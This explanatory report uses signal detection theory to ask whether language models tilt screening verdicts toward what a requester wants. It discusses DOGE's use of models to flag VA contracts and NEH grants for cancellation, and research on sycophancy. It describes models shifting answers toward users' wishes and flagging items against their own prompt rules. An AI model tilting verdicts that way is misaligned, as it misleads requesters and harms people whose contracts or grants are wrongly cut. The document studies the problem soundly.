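# Do language models tilt screening judgments toward the outcome a requester seems to want?

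## What is a screening judgment, and how can it tilt?

A screening judgment is a yes-or-no decision about whether an item belongs in a category that someone is looking for, repeated over many items. A researcher sorting abstracts for a medical review makes such judgments, as does an auditor checking invoices for errors. People now hand much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can judge thousands of short texts in an afternoon. Scientists use them to screen abstracts, engineers use them to screen code changes, and government officials have used them to screen grants and contracts. Whoever writes the prompt usually hopes for a certain kind of answer, and the wording often reveals that hope. The screen has tilted if this leads the model to put more items in the wanted category than the category's definition justifies.

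A manager pastes 1,000 budget lines into a language model and writes "find the items we can cut from this list". To give each line a yes or a no, the model needs an inclusion rule, which defines what counts, and a threshold, which sets how much evidence is enough to say that a line meets the rule. "Can cut" might mean that nobody has used the service for a year, that a cheaper substitute exists, or only that the organisation would survive without it, and these readings would produce very different lists. The threshold matters when the evidence is unclear. For example, a software licence with 40 seats and no login records may or may not be an unused service, but the model still has to decide whether to include it. The manager has specified neither the rule nor the threshold, but has shown a desire for cuts, and a model could set either one to suit that desire.

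Including a paper in a literature review means keeping it, but including a line on a cut list means removing it. In this report, "to flag" means to put an item in the category sought, whether that is "relevant", "faulty" or "cut". Over-inclusion means flagging items that the inclusion rule, correctly applied, would leave out. How much it matters depends on what happens to a flagged item. A reader can reject a wrongly flagged abstract in a few minutes, but a missed one may never turn up again, so reviewers often want a screen that errs toward flagging. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports models that caught the relevant records but over-included irrelevant ones, and attributes the over-inclusion partly to prompts written to miss as little as possible. On a cut list, the more harmful error is a wrong flag, which removes a line that should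 have stayed.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose that someone with time and good records has worked out the right answer for every budget line, and that 50 of the 1,000 really do meet the rule. These are the true members, and their share of the list, 5%, is the base rate. A model that flags 90% of the true members and 10% of everything else produces these counts:

| | True members (50) | Non-members (950) |
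|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 hits | 95 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 90% (45 of 50) and the false-alarm rate is 10% (95 of 950). The manager sees neither rate, only a list of 140 lines. Of those, 45 belong there, which gives the screen a precision of 32%. So a model that classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members correctly still produces a list that is about two-thirds wrong. This happens because non-members outnumber members nineteen to one, so the 10% of non-members flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of members flagged correctly.

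Base rates this low are common. The five medical and economic reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* had 20 eligible studies out of 3,966, 24 out of 3,147, 32 out of 3,096, 46 out of 695 and 70 out of 485. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) used five software engineering reviews chosen to span the range of base rates, which ran from 2.9% to 53%.

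Because so few items qualify, accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) is close to useless. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, rechecked the counts from a benchmark of 18 models and found one that scored 96% on a medical review by rejecting every paper, including all 172 relevant ones. The score was high because nearly all the papers were irrelevant.

### Threshold and discrimination

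A longer list can mean that the model has become worse at telling members from non-members, or that it now accepts weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these two explanations. In the theory, each item provides some amount of evidence for membership. Members tend to provide more than non-members, and the two groups form overlapping bell curves along one scale. The judge sets a threshold on that scale and flags every item above it.

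Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates, which assume that the curves are equally wide:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

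Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0, while z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. A common fix is to add half a count to the affected cell, as *Mistaking imagination for reality* does with data on human perception.

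For the budget screen, d′ = 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and c = 0, which means the line sits exactly between the two curves. A positive c means the model requires more evidence than this and flags less, while a negative c means it flags more readily. Psychologists call a positive c "conservative", which is confusing when the model is screening for something bad. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) point out in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* that a checker that is conservative about reporting errors is lenient toward the work it checks.

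Now hold d′ at 2.56, so that the model tells members from non-members exactly as well as before, and move only the line.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | c | Lines flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 73% | +0.68 | 60 | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 140 | 32% |
| 25% | 97% | −0.61 | 286 | 17% |

From the middle row to the bottom one, the flagged list doubles in length and its precision halves. The additions include about 142 non-members and only three or four true members. About 2.4% of the newly flagged lines belong in the category, which is worse than drawing lines at random from the original list, where 5% do. The manager could still reasonably feel that the model has become more thorough, because it has found more true members.

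The same shift does far less harm when members are common. With 500 true members among the 1,000, the list would grow from 500 to about 610 and precision would fall from 90% to 80%. In the review with 20 eligible studies among 3,966, the number of flagged papers would rise from about 413 to just over 1,000, and precision would fall from 4% to 2%. The odds that a flagged item is a true member equal the odds before screening multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. In the example, the tilt cuts that ratio from 9 to a little under 4, whatever the base rate. When members are common, the starting odds are high enough that most flagged items are still true members. When members are rare, nearly everything on the list is already a false alarm, so the list grows almost in proportion to the false-alarm rate.

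Discrimination and threshold also vary separately in real screens, as two models in the medical review that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed show. Llama3-Athene, with 70 billion parameters, flagged 129 papers and found 47 of the 172 relevant ones. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B flagged 363 and found 82, so it found more relevant papers but also made more false alarms. The formulas give d′ values of 1.47 for Llama3-Athene and 1.46 for Llama 3.1 8B, with c at 1.34 and 0.79. The two models separated relevant from irrelevant papers equally well, and both had strict thresholds, though Llama3-Athene's was much stricter. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* provides an example of a loose threshold. It tested 515 prompts in 12,360 runs and reports an average hit rate of 83.6%, a false-alarm rate of 63.4% and a precision of 18.5%. Those averages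 correspond to a d′ of 0.6 and a c of −0.7, but only very roughly, because they pool quite different prompts. The threshold is about as loose as in the bottom row of the table, and the discrimination is far weaker.

Distinguishing a shift in threshold from a change in the ability to tell cases apart requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. According to *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), research on human vigilance went wrong by neglecting the false-alarm rate. People who watch for rare targets catch fewer as time passes, and psychologists long attributed the decline to fading attention, although a stricter threshold would also lower the hit rate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial language models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. All four labelled at most 16% of the AI messages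 as AI, but their confidence ratings showed that these low hit rates had different causes. The largest model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked AI messages above human ones well over half the time, so it had usable evidence but applied a very strict threshold. The smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked them the wrong way round, which no change of threshold could fix.

A shift in c also doesn't identify its own cause, because c reflects every habit that makes one answer more likely than the other, including a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the question so that "No" meant "go ahead". Four of the models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they favoured the word "No", while the other twelve were reluctant under both wordings.

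The way items are presented to the model also affects its verdicts. Hida and colleagues ran their five reviews through Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini, either one abstract at a time or in batches of 20. For Llama, batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of the verdicts, depending on the review. The share of flagged abstracts rose by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews with low base rates and fell by 25 points in the balanced one, which would fit a tendency to flag a moderate number of abstracts per batch. These shifts occurred with no change in what the requester wanted, so a longer list of flagged abstracts is weak evidence of a response to the requester unless everything else in the set-up stayed the same.

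Moving the threshold is also sometimes correct, because a judge who learns that members are rare should ask for more evidence before flagging. How well models do this is unsettled. When Hida and colleagues added one sentence with the true base rate to their single-abstract prompts, at most 6.3% of verdicts changed in any review, and performance did not reliably improve. Laubrock found that most post-trained models (text predictors trained further to act as assistants) moved by more than the stated odds warranted. The two studies used different tasks and measures. Laubrock tracked the odds a model assigned to each answer, which can shift substantially without changing the verdict.

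### Sycophancy, demand effects and goal-revealing framing

A model is sycophantic when it shifts toward what a user believes or wants without evidence that justifies the shift. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) applies the term when a model's support for a factual claim moves toward the user's apparent stance by more than any new evidence from the user justifies. It excludes instructions whose premise a model may reasonably accept. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) requires a stated or implied cue from the user, a response that moves toward it, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", such as factual grounding or scrutiny of premises. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and concluded that the field has no agreed definition. Its taxonomy does include responses to implicit signals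 in how a user frames a prompt, and a hopeful screening request would most likely belong in that category.

A demand effect is a change in a subject's or annotator's answers that comes from guessing what the researcher hopes to find. The idea goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed how eagerly people in experiments played the "good subject". McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, summarise his original account as saying that subjects responded to a researcher's implicit preferences, not to explicit instructions. The effect does not always appear, even in people. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) revealed the hypothesis to some of their 2,252 online participants. This changed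 what those participants believed about the study but did not measurably change what they did.

Goal-revealing framing is prompt text that shows what outcome the requester wants without changing the inclusion rule. For example, a prompt might say "We have to find savings this quarter" above an unchanged definition of an unused licence. "Count a licence as unused after six months without a login" doesn't qualify because it rewrites the rule, so a longer list is what the requester asked for. The manager's request to find what "we can cut" is harder to classify because its only inclusion rule is the wish itself.

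A clean test of the tilt would run the same items, with known answers, through the same model twice, add only the requester's goal the second time, and compare both d′ and c. The base-rate experiment by Hida and colleagues nearly has that form, but its extra sentence stated a fact about the list. In another close test, Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three models check correct and faulty mathematical solutions, keeping the wording of the task identical and changing only what came before it in the conversation. After an exchange in which the model had audited and repaired a different solution, the threshold moved toward flagging less in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain in discrimination. So the text around a fixed task can shift c, although in this experiment that text was a finished piece of work and didn't express a preferred result.

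## What happened when officials used models to find things to cut?

In 2025, US officials used language models to pick out contracts and grants to end, and the prompts used in two cases later became public. Both came from staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Donald Trump created that January. The prompts differed greatly in how much they revealed about the outcome the staff wanted. The one used at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to military veterans, explicitly mentioned termination. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives, the official asked only whether a project related to a certain topic.

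### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

An executive order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started there on 17 March and finished the first version of a screening tool on his second day. The tool labelled a contract "munchable" if it looked fit to cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the results and reports that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It doesn't report how many contracts the tool processed, so we can't calculate the flag rate.

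The tool made two passes over each contract. On the first, the model copied out facts such as the vendor and the price, writing "Not found" for anything missing. On the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable." Each pass included only the first 10,000 characters of the document, roughly 2,500 words. Each also began with a general instruction about what to cut, even when the model only had to copy out facts.

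*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a ProPublica analysis reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, includes long extracts from the prompt. Lavingia listed direct patient care as not munchable, along with necessary consultants whom employees could not replace. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, and so was any service that in-house staff could easily provide. ProPublica reviewed the model's justifications and found that these last two criteria influenced its decisions most. Nearly every justification mentioned direct patient care, and in a third of cases the model flagged a contract because staff could supposedly do the work.

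The requester's goal is visible throughout the prompt, starting with the name of the category. For contracts that fix terms but leave the quantity open, Lavingia also told the model to "be more aggressive about termination" unless the contract covered core medical services or benefits processing, which is an instruction to lower the threshold. The prompt therefore combines framing that reveals the goal with direct orders about the rule and the threshold, and those orders would lengthen the list of contracts to cut even without the framing.

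Later edits to the prompt also favored cutting. The prompt contains three clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and each expands what counts as munchable, for example by adding backup administrative roles. Lavingia told ProPublica that they probably came from a session in which a colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found no clarification prompted by a contract that the model had wrongly flagged. Correcting only the misses lengthens the list of flagged contracts even if the requester's wishes don't affect the model's judgments, so the tilt here could come from the people editing the prompt.

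Lavingia also wrote protections into the prompt, including a list of 17 kinds of audit, inspection and accreditation review that the model should never flag. The model flagged many audit and compliance contracts anyway. In one justification, it wrote that the services were "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but classed them as a "soft service", meaning support work that the prompt treated as munchable. The protected list includes audits of medical billing, so the model seems to have flagged a contract that the prompt's own rule protected. A strong emphasis on cutting could explain this, or the model may have lost track of a long and partly contradictory set of instructions.

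In the oddest case, the model flagged a contract after marking every field "Not found". It cited a lack of evidence for "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assumed that the contract covered administrative work. The contract actually paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to reposition patients. Lavingia had described what to protect and made anything far from patient care munchable, so a contract with no visible link to care was munchable by default. The published extracts include an "N/A" answer for contract modifications but none for cases with too little information.

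The extracts name diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) initiatives as "munchable" three times, yet the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract would rarely mention such initiatives. The result counts against the idea that the model simply supplied whatever the prompt asked for, at least when it had other grounds for flagging contracts.

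The model also made errors that had little to do with anyone's wishes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica journalists, emphasized the prompt's ambiguity. He told GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, that leaving a prompt open to interpretation gives the model room to make something up.

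Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that no contract ended "without human review". He had put the munchable contracts at the top of his list and handed it to VA employees. A VA spokesman also described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA later canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Human review can keep a wrongly flagged contract from being canceled, but it doesn't change how many contracts the model wrongly flags.

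### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

Executive orders of January 2025 directed agencies to end grants connected with DEI. In response, NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable, according to how far they promoted DEI and related causes. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, then searched grants rated not applicable for more to terminate. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how he did it. Colleen McMahon is the federal judge who decided the lawsuits that scholarly associations and grant recipients brought over the cancellations.

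Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual reply of under 120 characters, with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, published the full prompt in its list of exhibits (ACLS (2026)). The only other instruction was a ban on two stock phrases. The prompt did not mention cancellation, savings or disapproval of DEI. Fox testified that he wanted to bring out why a grant might relate to DEI, but he did not say so in the prompt. He also did not define DEI, and he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

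Several counts from this episode circulate, and they measure different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grant descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants flagged as related to DEI, or 91% of those submitted |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared |

The number of descriptions comes from the list of exhibits, and the other three counts come from McMahon. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, gives 1,163 submissions, but the descriptions fill rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet, which makes 1,162. The often quoted 97% appears to be the share of active grants that DOGE terminated (1,477 terminated and 40 spared), so it is little evidence of how the model judged them. ChatGPT answered "No" for about 105 grants, more than twice as many as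 DOGE spared. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to keep any project whose listed rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused.

Whether 91% is too many depends on the rule, and Fox's was extremely broad because "at all" meant that even the faintest connection to diversity counted. The law that created the NEH directs it to support work on the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, among others, so many of its grants have some such connection. Staff had also rated projects on a narrower question. A history of Black children in the Atlantic world relates to diversity without promoting any policy, so staff could reasonably rate it not applicable and the model could reasonably answer "Yes". A high base rate under the broad rule would account for part of the 91% without any tilt.

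It would not explain everything. McMahon describes a flagged edition of inscribed Roman laws, which ChatGPT linked to DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". ChatGPT also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert tapes. All three are false positives under almost any definition of DEI. Some flags look like simple word matching. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum, for example, citing its promise of an "inclusive" visitor experience. The required format may also have contributed to such answers, because ChatGPT had to give its verdict first and then justify it.

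Still, the model did not answer "Yes" to everything. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them. One was for a museum in High Point, North Carolina, and ChatGPT's stated reason was that better preservation would give "diverse audiences" greater access to the collections. It answered "No" for a war-literature programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas, but "Yes" for discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans. So its answers followed some notion of DEI, applied loosely and inconsistently.

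McMahon writes that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests what the officials were looking for and had supplied rationales to satisfy them. As support, she points out that many of the rationales contain little reasoning. Her explanation is a conjecture, not a finding of fact, and nobody tested it. Repetition could have influenced the rationales only if earlier requests were in the model's context, as they would be in one long conversation. A 120-character limit and an undefined term would also be likely to produce thin reasoning.

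In May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and Fox had called the model's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. She also noted that neither Fox nor the government could identify one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. The evidence about human review is much fuller here than for the VA contracts, and it shows that almost none took place. The ruling settles who is legally responsible for the classifications, but the court did not need to decide why ChatGPT produced so many of them.

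### A journalists' run on science grants

ProPublica gave a model a much more pointed request. Early in 2025 Senator Ted Cruz released a database of about 3,500 National Science Foundation grants that, he said, favoured radical political perspectives. His committee's staff had built it by searching project descriptions for 699 key terms. ProPublica asked one of the models behind ChatGPT to act as an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI, and to evaluate every description. The prompt implied that there was something to find. The reporters said the model tried to describe how each project might fit those themes.

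The reporters, by contrast, wanted to find grants that Cruz's staff had flagged by mistake, so they focused on the cases where the model found nothing and then read the researchers' summaries themselves. One project they found was a device to treat severe bleeding, which the committee seems to have flagged because of words such as "victims" and "trauma".

ProPublica's use of the blanks was sensible, because a looser threshold makes a screen's rejections more reliable, though its flags become less so. In the earlier budget example, about 0.6% of the unflagged lines are true members at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and about 0.2% at 25%. The method could work even with a tilted model, as long as the model could still find nothing in some descriptions. The run is therefore poor evidence about the size of a tilt. The reporters also do not say how many blanks they got, and they had asked the model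 to look for a fit, so when it tried to describe one, it was partly following instructions.

Cruz's database also shows that a screen can flag too much without any sensitivity to what a requester wants. The keyword search caught a study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because the application contained "diversify" and "female". When ChatGPT flags a whaling museum over the word "inclusive", the result looks much the same, so the flag alone doesn't show whether the model was matching words or favoring the outcome the requester seemed to want.

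### Why the causes stay tangled

Nobody ran the same contracts or grants through the same model with a neutral prompt. At the VA, any of four things could explain why the model flagged the ceiling lifts: a vague rule that left unknown contracts "munchable", an input too short to show what the money bought, an old model, or a prompt that made clear what DOGE wanted. At the NEH, a revealed goal is the least likely explanation, because Fox's prompt didn't state one. The 91% flag rate is therefore a poor measure of how the model responded to the requester's wishes, even though it is the only known flag rate of the three.

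The NEH prompt would be easy to turn into an experiment. One version could drop "at all", another could define DEI, and a third could keep Fox's wording and add that DOGE planned to cancel every grant marked "Yes". Comparing how many grants each version flagged would show which change mattered. Calculating d′ and c would also require a correct label for each grant, and the officials involved could not have agreed on those labels. ChatGPT flagged a grant for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. Fox testified that this classification was correct because the documentary focused on a single race, but McDonald testified that the documentary did not involve DEI.

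## How can bias be told apart from a fair response to the goal?

Suppose someone ran the NEH experiment and ChatGPT flagged more grants when the prompt mentioned the planned cancellations. The extra flags could still be reasonable, because a goal can give information that a careful reader should use, such as which kind of error is worse, how common true matches are, or what a vague term means. But it may show only that the requester wants a long list.

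| What the goal conveys | Example from the budget screen | What may fairly change |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cost of errors | "We'll check every line before we cut it" | The threshold |
| Base rate | "Last year a fifth of these licences were unused" | The estimated probability for each line |
| Meaning of a vague term | "By 'can cut' I mean that a free tool would do the job" | The inclusion rule |
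| A bare wish | "I'm really hoping for a long list" | Nothing |

Bayes' rule explains why the base rate should affect a judgment and the manager's wish shouldn't. The base rate sets the starting odds, and evidence about a particular licence multiplies them, as a flag did in the first section. Suppose a licence's records are nine times as likely if it is unused as if it is used, so they multiply the odds that it is unused by nine. If 5% of licences are unused, the probability that this one is unused is then 32%. If 20% are unused, it is 69%, so learning the base rate can fairly change a "no" to a "yes". The manager's wish applies equally to every licence on the list, so it is as likely to appear beside a used licence as an unused one and multiplies the odds by one.

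Real prompts rarely convey only a wish, and a helpful reader infers the purpose behind them. A colleague asked to "find savings" will guess that money is short, that the manager suspects waste, and that someone will check the list before acting on it. All of these guesses concern how much each kind of mistake matters, how common waste is, or what the request means. Once the prompt specifies those things, the colleague has nothing further to infer from a wish for a longer list.

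The purpose of a request can also be a reason to flag fewer grants. If officials plan to cancel every grant marked "Yes" without reading it, a wrong "Yes" does more damage than it would in a casual survey, so a careful reader would demand more evidence. If a model flags more grants after learning of the planned cancellations, the increase is hard to justify by the request's purpose.

### What the costs justify

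Let p be the probability that a line is a true member, C_FA the cost of a wrongful flag (a false alarm) and C_miss the cost of leaving out a true member. Assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the line then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off for flagging a licence is a 0.8 probability that it is unused. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, the cut-off is 0.2. A licence with a 0.4 probability of being unused should therefore be left out in the first case and flagged in the second, even though the evidence about it is the same. Counting the less serious error as 1, the expected loss in the first case is 2.4 for flagging the licence and 0.4 for leaving it out. In the second case, it is 0.6 for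 flagging it and 1.6 for leaving it out.

When the cut-off moves, only decisions about items between the old and new cut-offs should change. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from software testing at Mozilla, where a failed test may reveal a real fault or a passing glitch. Dismissing a real fault wastes two hours of work, undoing a harmless change wastes one, and asking a person takes fifteen minutes either way. To lose the least time on average, the screen should dismiss the failure if the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, undo the change if it is above 0.75, and ask a person in between. Moving an estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 doesn't change the decision, so when a screen can refer cases to a person, it can make quite large errors in the middle of the scale without changing what it does.

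The costs also imply how far the threshold c should move. With the bell curves from the first section, the cheapest threshold is

c = ln[(non-members / members) × (C_FA / C_miss)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the budget screen, non-members outnumber members nineteen to one and d′ is 2.56. Equal costs would call for a c of 1.15. The screen's actual c of 0 would suit only a manager for whom one missed saving was as bad as nineteen wrongful flags. Making misses four times as costly as wrongful flags lowers the best c from 1.15 to 0.61. A goal that conveyed those costs would justify a shift of that size, and a much larger shift would need some other excuse.

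The licence's estimated probability should stay at 0.4 when the cut-off moves. One way to test this is to ask for the probability and the decision separately and see which one the goal changes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first gave small models the facts of a case, without mentioning actions or costs, and averaged five probability estimates. In a fresh conversation, they added the costs and asked for a probability and an action. Comparing the answers distinguishes a model that changes its estimate because the stakes changed from one that keeps its estimate but picks an action that contradicts it. The small models made both mistakes before special training.

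Estimates also vary from one run to the next, so some movement is just noise. Yamin and colleagues calculated that if repeated answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a model whose estimates aren't affected by the costs will still appear to move by about 4.4 points on average. They also replaced a cost in some prompts with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The correct response to these prompts was to report a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. When a manager reveals a wish but no costs, that would often be a better reply than a confident list.

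Larger models fail the test too, though their failure doesn't look much like eagerness to please. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models for the probability that a code change would fail its tests. Half of the 720 changes had failed. When the prompt described approving a bad change as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the cut-off for rejection fell from 0.5 to about 0.09. The reported probabilities should not have changed, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average. Much of that was noise, since repeating an unchanged prompt also moved them. The movement beyond noise was 2 to 7 points and was clear for three of the four models.

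When only the costs changed, the models' probability estimates did not all move in the same direction. Mistral-medium-3.5 gave the cut-off printed in the prompt as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases where a second model had raised no warning, and never did so when the prompt left that number out. It may have copied the number, or chosen a verdict and worked backwards. Changing a probability when only the costs change is a sign of faulty reasoning, but it would show a tilt toward the requester only if the estimates moved consistently in the direction the requester prefers. Kudum and colleagues also lowered the stated failure rate from 50% to 10%, which should reduce the estimates. All four models reduced them, by 9 to 24 points on average.

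### Checking a model against its own beliefs

Many screening judgments have no agreed answer, as the dispute over the Colfax Massacre documentary showed. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for one by testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule turns those three numbers into the probability the model should report after seeing the evidence.

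For instance, a model might estimate a 0.4 chance that a licence is unused, and a 0.6 chance that the records would show a switch to a rival product if it is unused, against 0.3 if it is used. If the records do show a switch, the model should report (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.57. If it reports 0.75 once the manager adds "I believe this one is unused", its answer is 18 percentage points higher than its own estimates imply.

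That overshoot is not necessarily sycophancy, because the manager may know something the model doesn't. Atwell and colleagues compare prompts with no opinion, a named stranger's opinion, and the same opinion held by the user. They count as sycophancy only the extra shift when the opinion is the user's rather than the stranger's. The tasks were predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging what is acceptable in different cultures. All six models in the main comparison shifted more for the user's opinion than for the stranger's. The total shift would take an estimate of 50% to about 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 76% for Llama 3.2 1B. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift already appeared with the stranger's opinion.

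Better results after revealing a goal don't prove that the model used the goal properly, because sycophancy can improve answers by accident. The user's opinion generally pushed a model further from the consistent answer when it had already reacted too strongly to the evidence, and closer when it had reacted too weakly. GPT-4o-mini's error rose by about 0.10 in the first situation and fell by about 0.10 in the second, so its average error hardly changed. A screen with a very strict threshold could improve in the same way if the requester hoped for more flags.

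A model with absurd but consistent beliefs passes this test. The comparison with a stranger is also fair only if the stranger and the user are equally well informed, and a manager usually knows more about the budget than "Emma" does. This second problem doesn't arise when the user only expresses a wish, because a wish contains no evidence whoever expresses it, so a consistent model would give the same answer as before.

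### Is sycophancy a kind of updating?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that models adopt a user's false claims out of a wish to please. They see it as one case of a generally useful tendency to revise answers in light of whatever the prompt contains. They added a sentence backing a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that four commercial models had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from a professor or a textbook than from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. The user still had a little more influence than an unnamed friend.

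The researchers then tested two versions, one in which the user would read the answer and might respond, and one in which only a private grader would read it. The false claim had a similar effect in both. This counts against the idea that the models were seeking immediate approval, although training on human approval could still have taught them to respond this way.

If this account is right, a low sycophancy score may only indicate stubbornness. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted suggestions from a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the suggestion would have corrected the model's wrong answer. A test for tilt in screening should therefore also check that the model still responds to stated costs and base rates, because a screen that ignores everything the requester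 writes would otherwise pass and be of little use.

In one part of the study, Shapira and colleagues gave two small open models prompts that come close to a bare wish, such as "I really want the answer to be" followed by an option. Both models often changed correct answers, as if the wish were evidence. Llama-3.1-8B changed 58% to 66% of its correct answers, depending on the set of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B changed 74% to 83%. Wishes influenced Llama about as much as stated beliefs or doubts did, and influenced Qwen considerably more.

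An instruction against sycophancy reduced the effect of wishes much more than the effect of beliefs. In Llama, the effect of wishes fell to about 4%, while beliefs and doubts still changed around a fifth of the answers. This suggests that even a small model can give a wish less weight than an opinion when prompted. However, these models are now old, and each wish in the test named one particular answer, whereas a manager who hopes for a long list hasn't said which lines should be on it.

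### Building the decisive experiment

Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o-mini score the tone of company earnings calls from −1 to 1. They used two prompts that were identical except that one added a sentence saying the score would later help to predict stock returns. Scores from that prompt predicted returns better, but only for months before the model's training data ended, so the goal hadn't made the model better at reading earnings calls. However, the stated goal didn't favour a high or a low score. A test of screening would need yes-or-no verdicts and a requester who prefers one of them.

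The first requirement is a set of items with known answers. For example, an experimenter could take 1,000 software licences, of which complete login records show that 500 are unused. The model would see only an extract from each record, so some cases would be doubtful even though the experimenter knows the right answer. The even split lets the experimenter measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equally well, and anyone can later calculate precision for a more realistic base rate.

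The next step is to write two inclusion rules. The vague rule covers any licence the organisation could do without. The precise rule defines an unused licence as one with no login for six months, and states that half of the licences qualify and that both kinds of error are equally serious. Without those two statements, a model could infer something about the base rate or the relative seriousness of the errors from "find what to cut". Under the vague rule, the answer key represents only one possible reading, so extra flags aren't necessarily mistakes.

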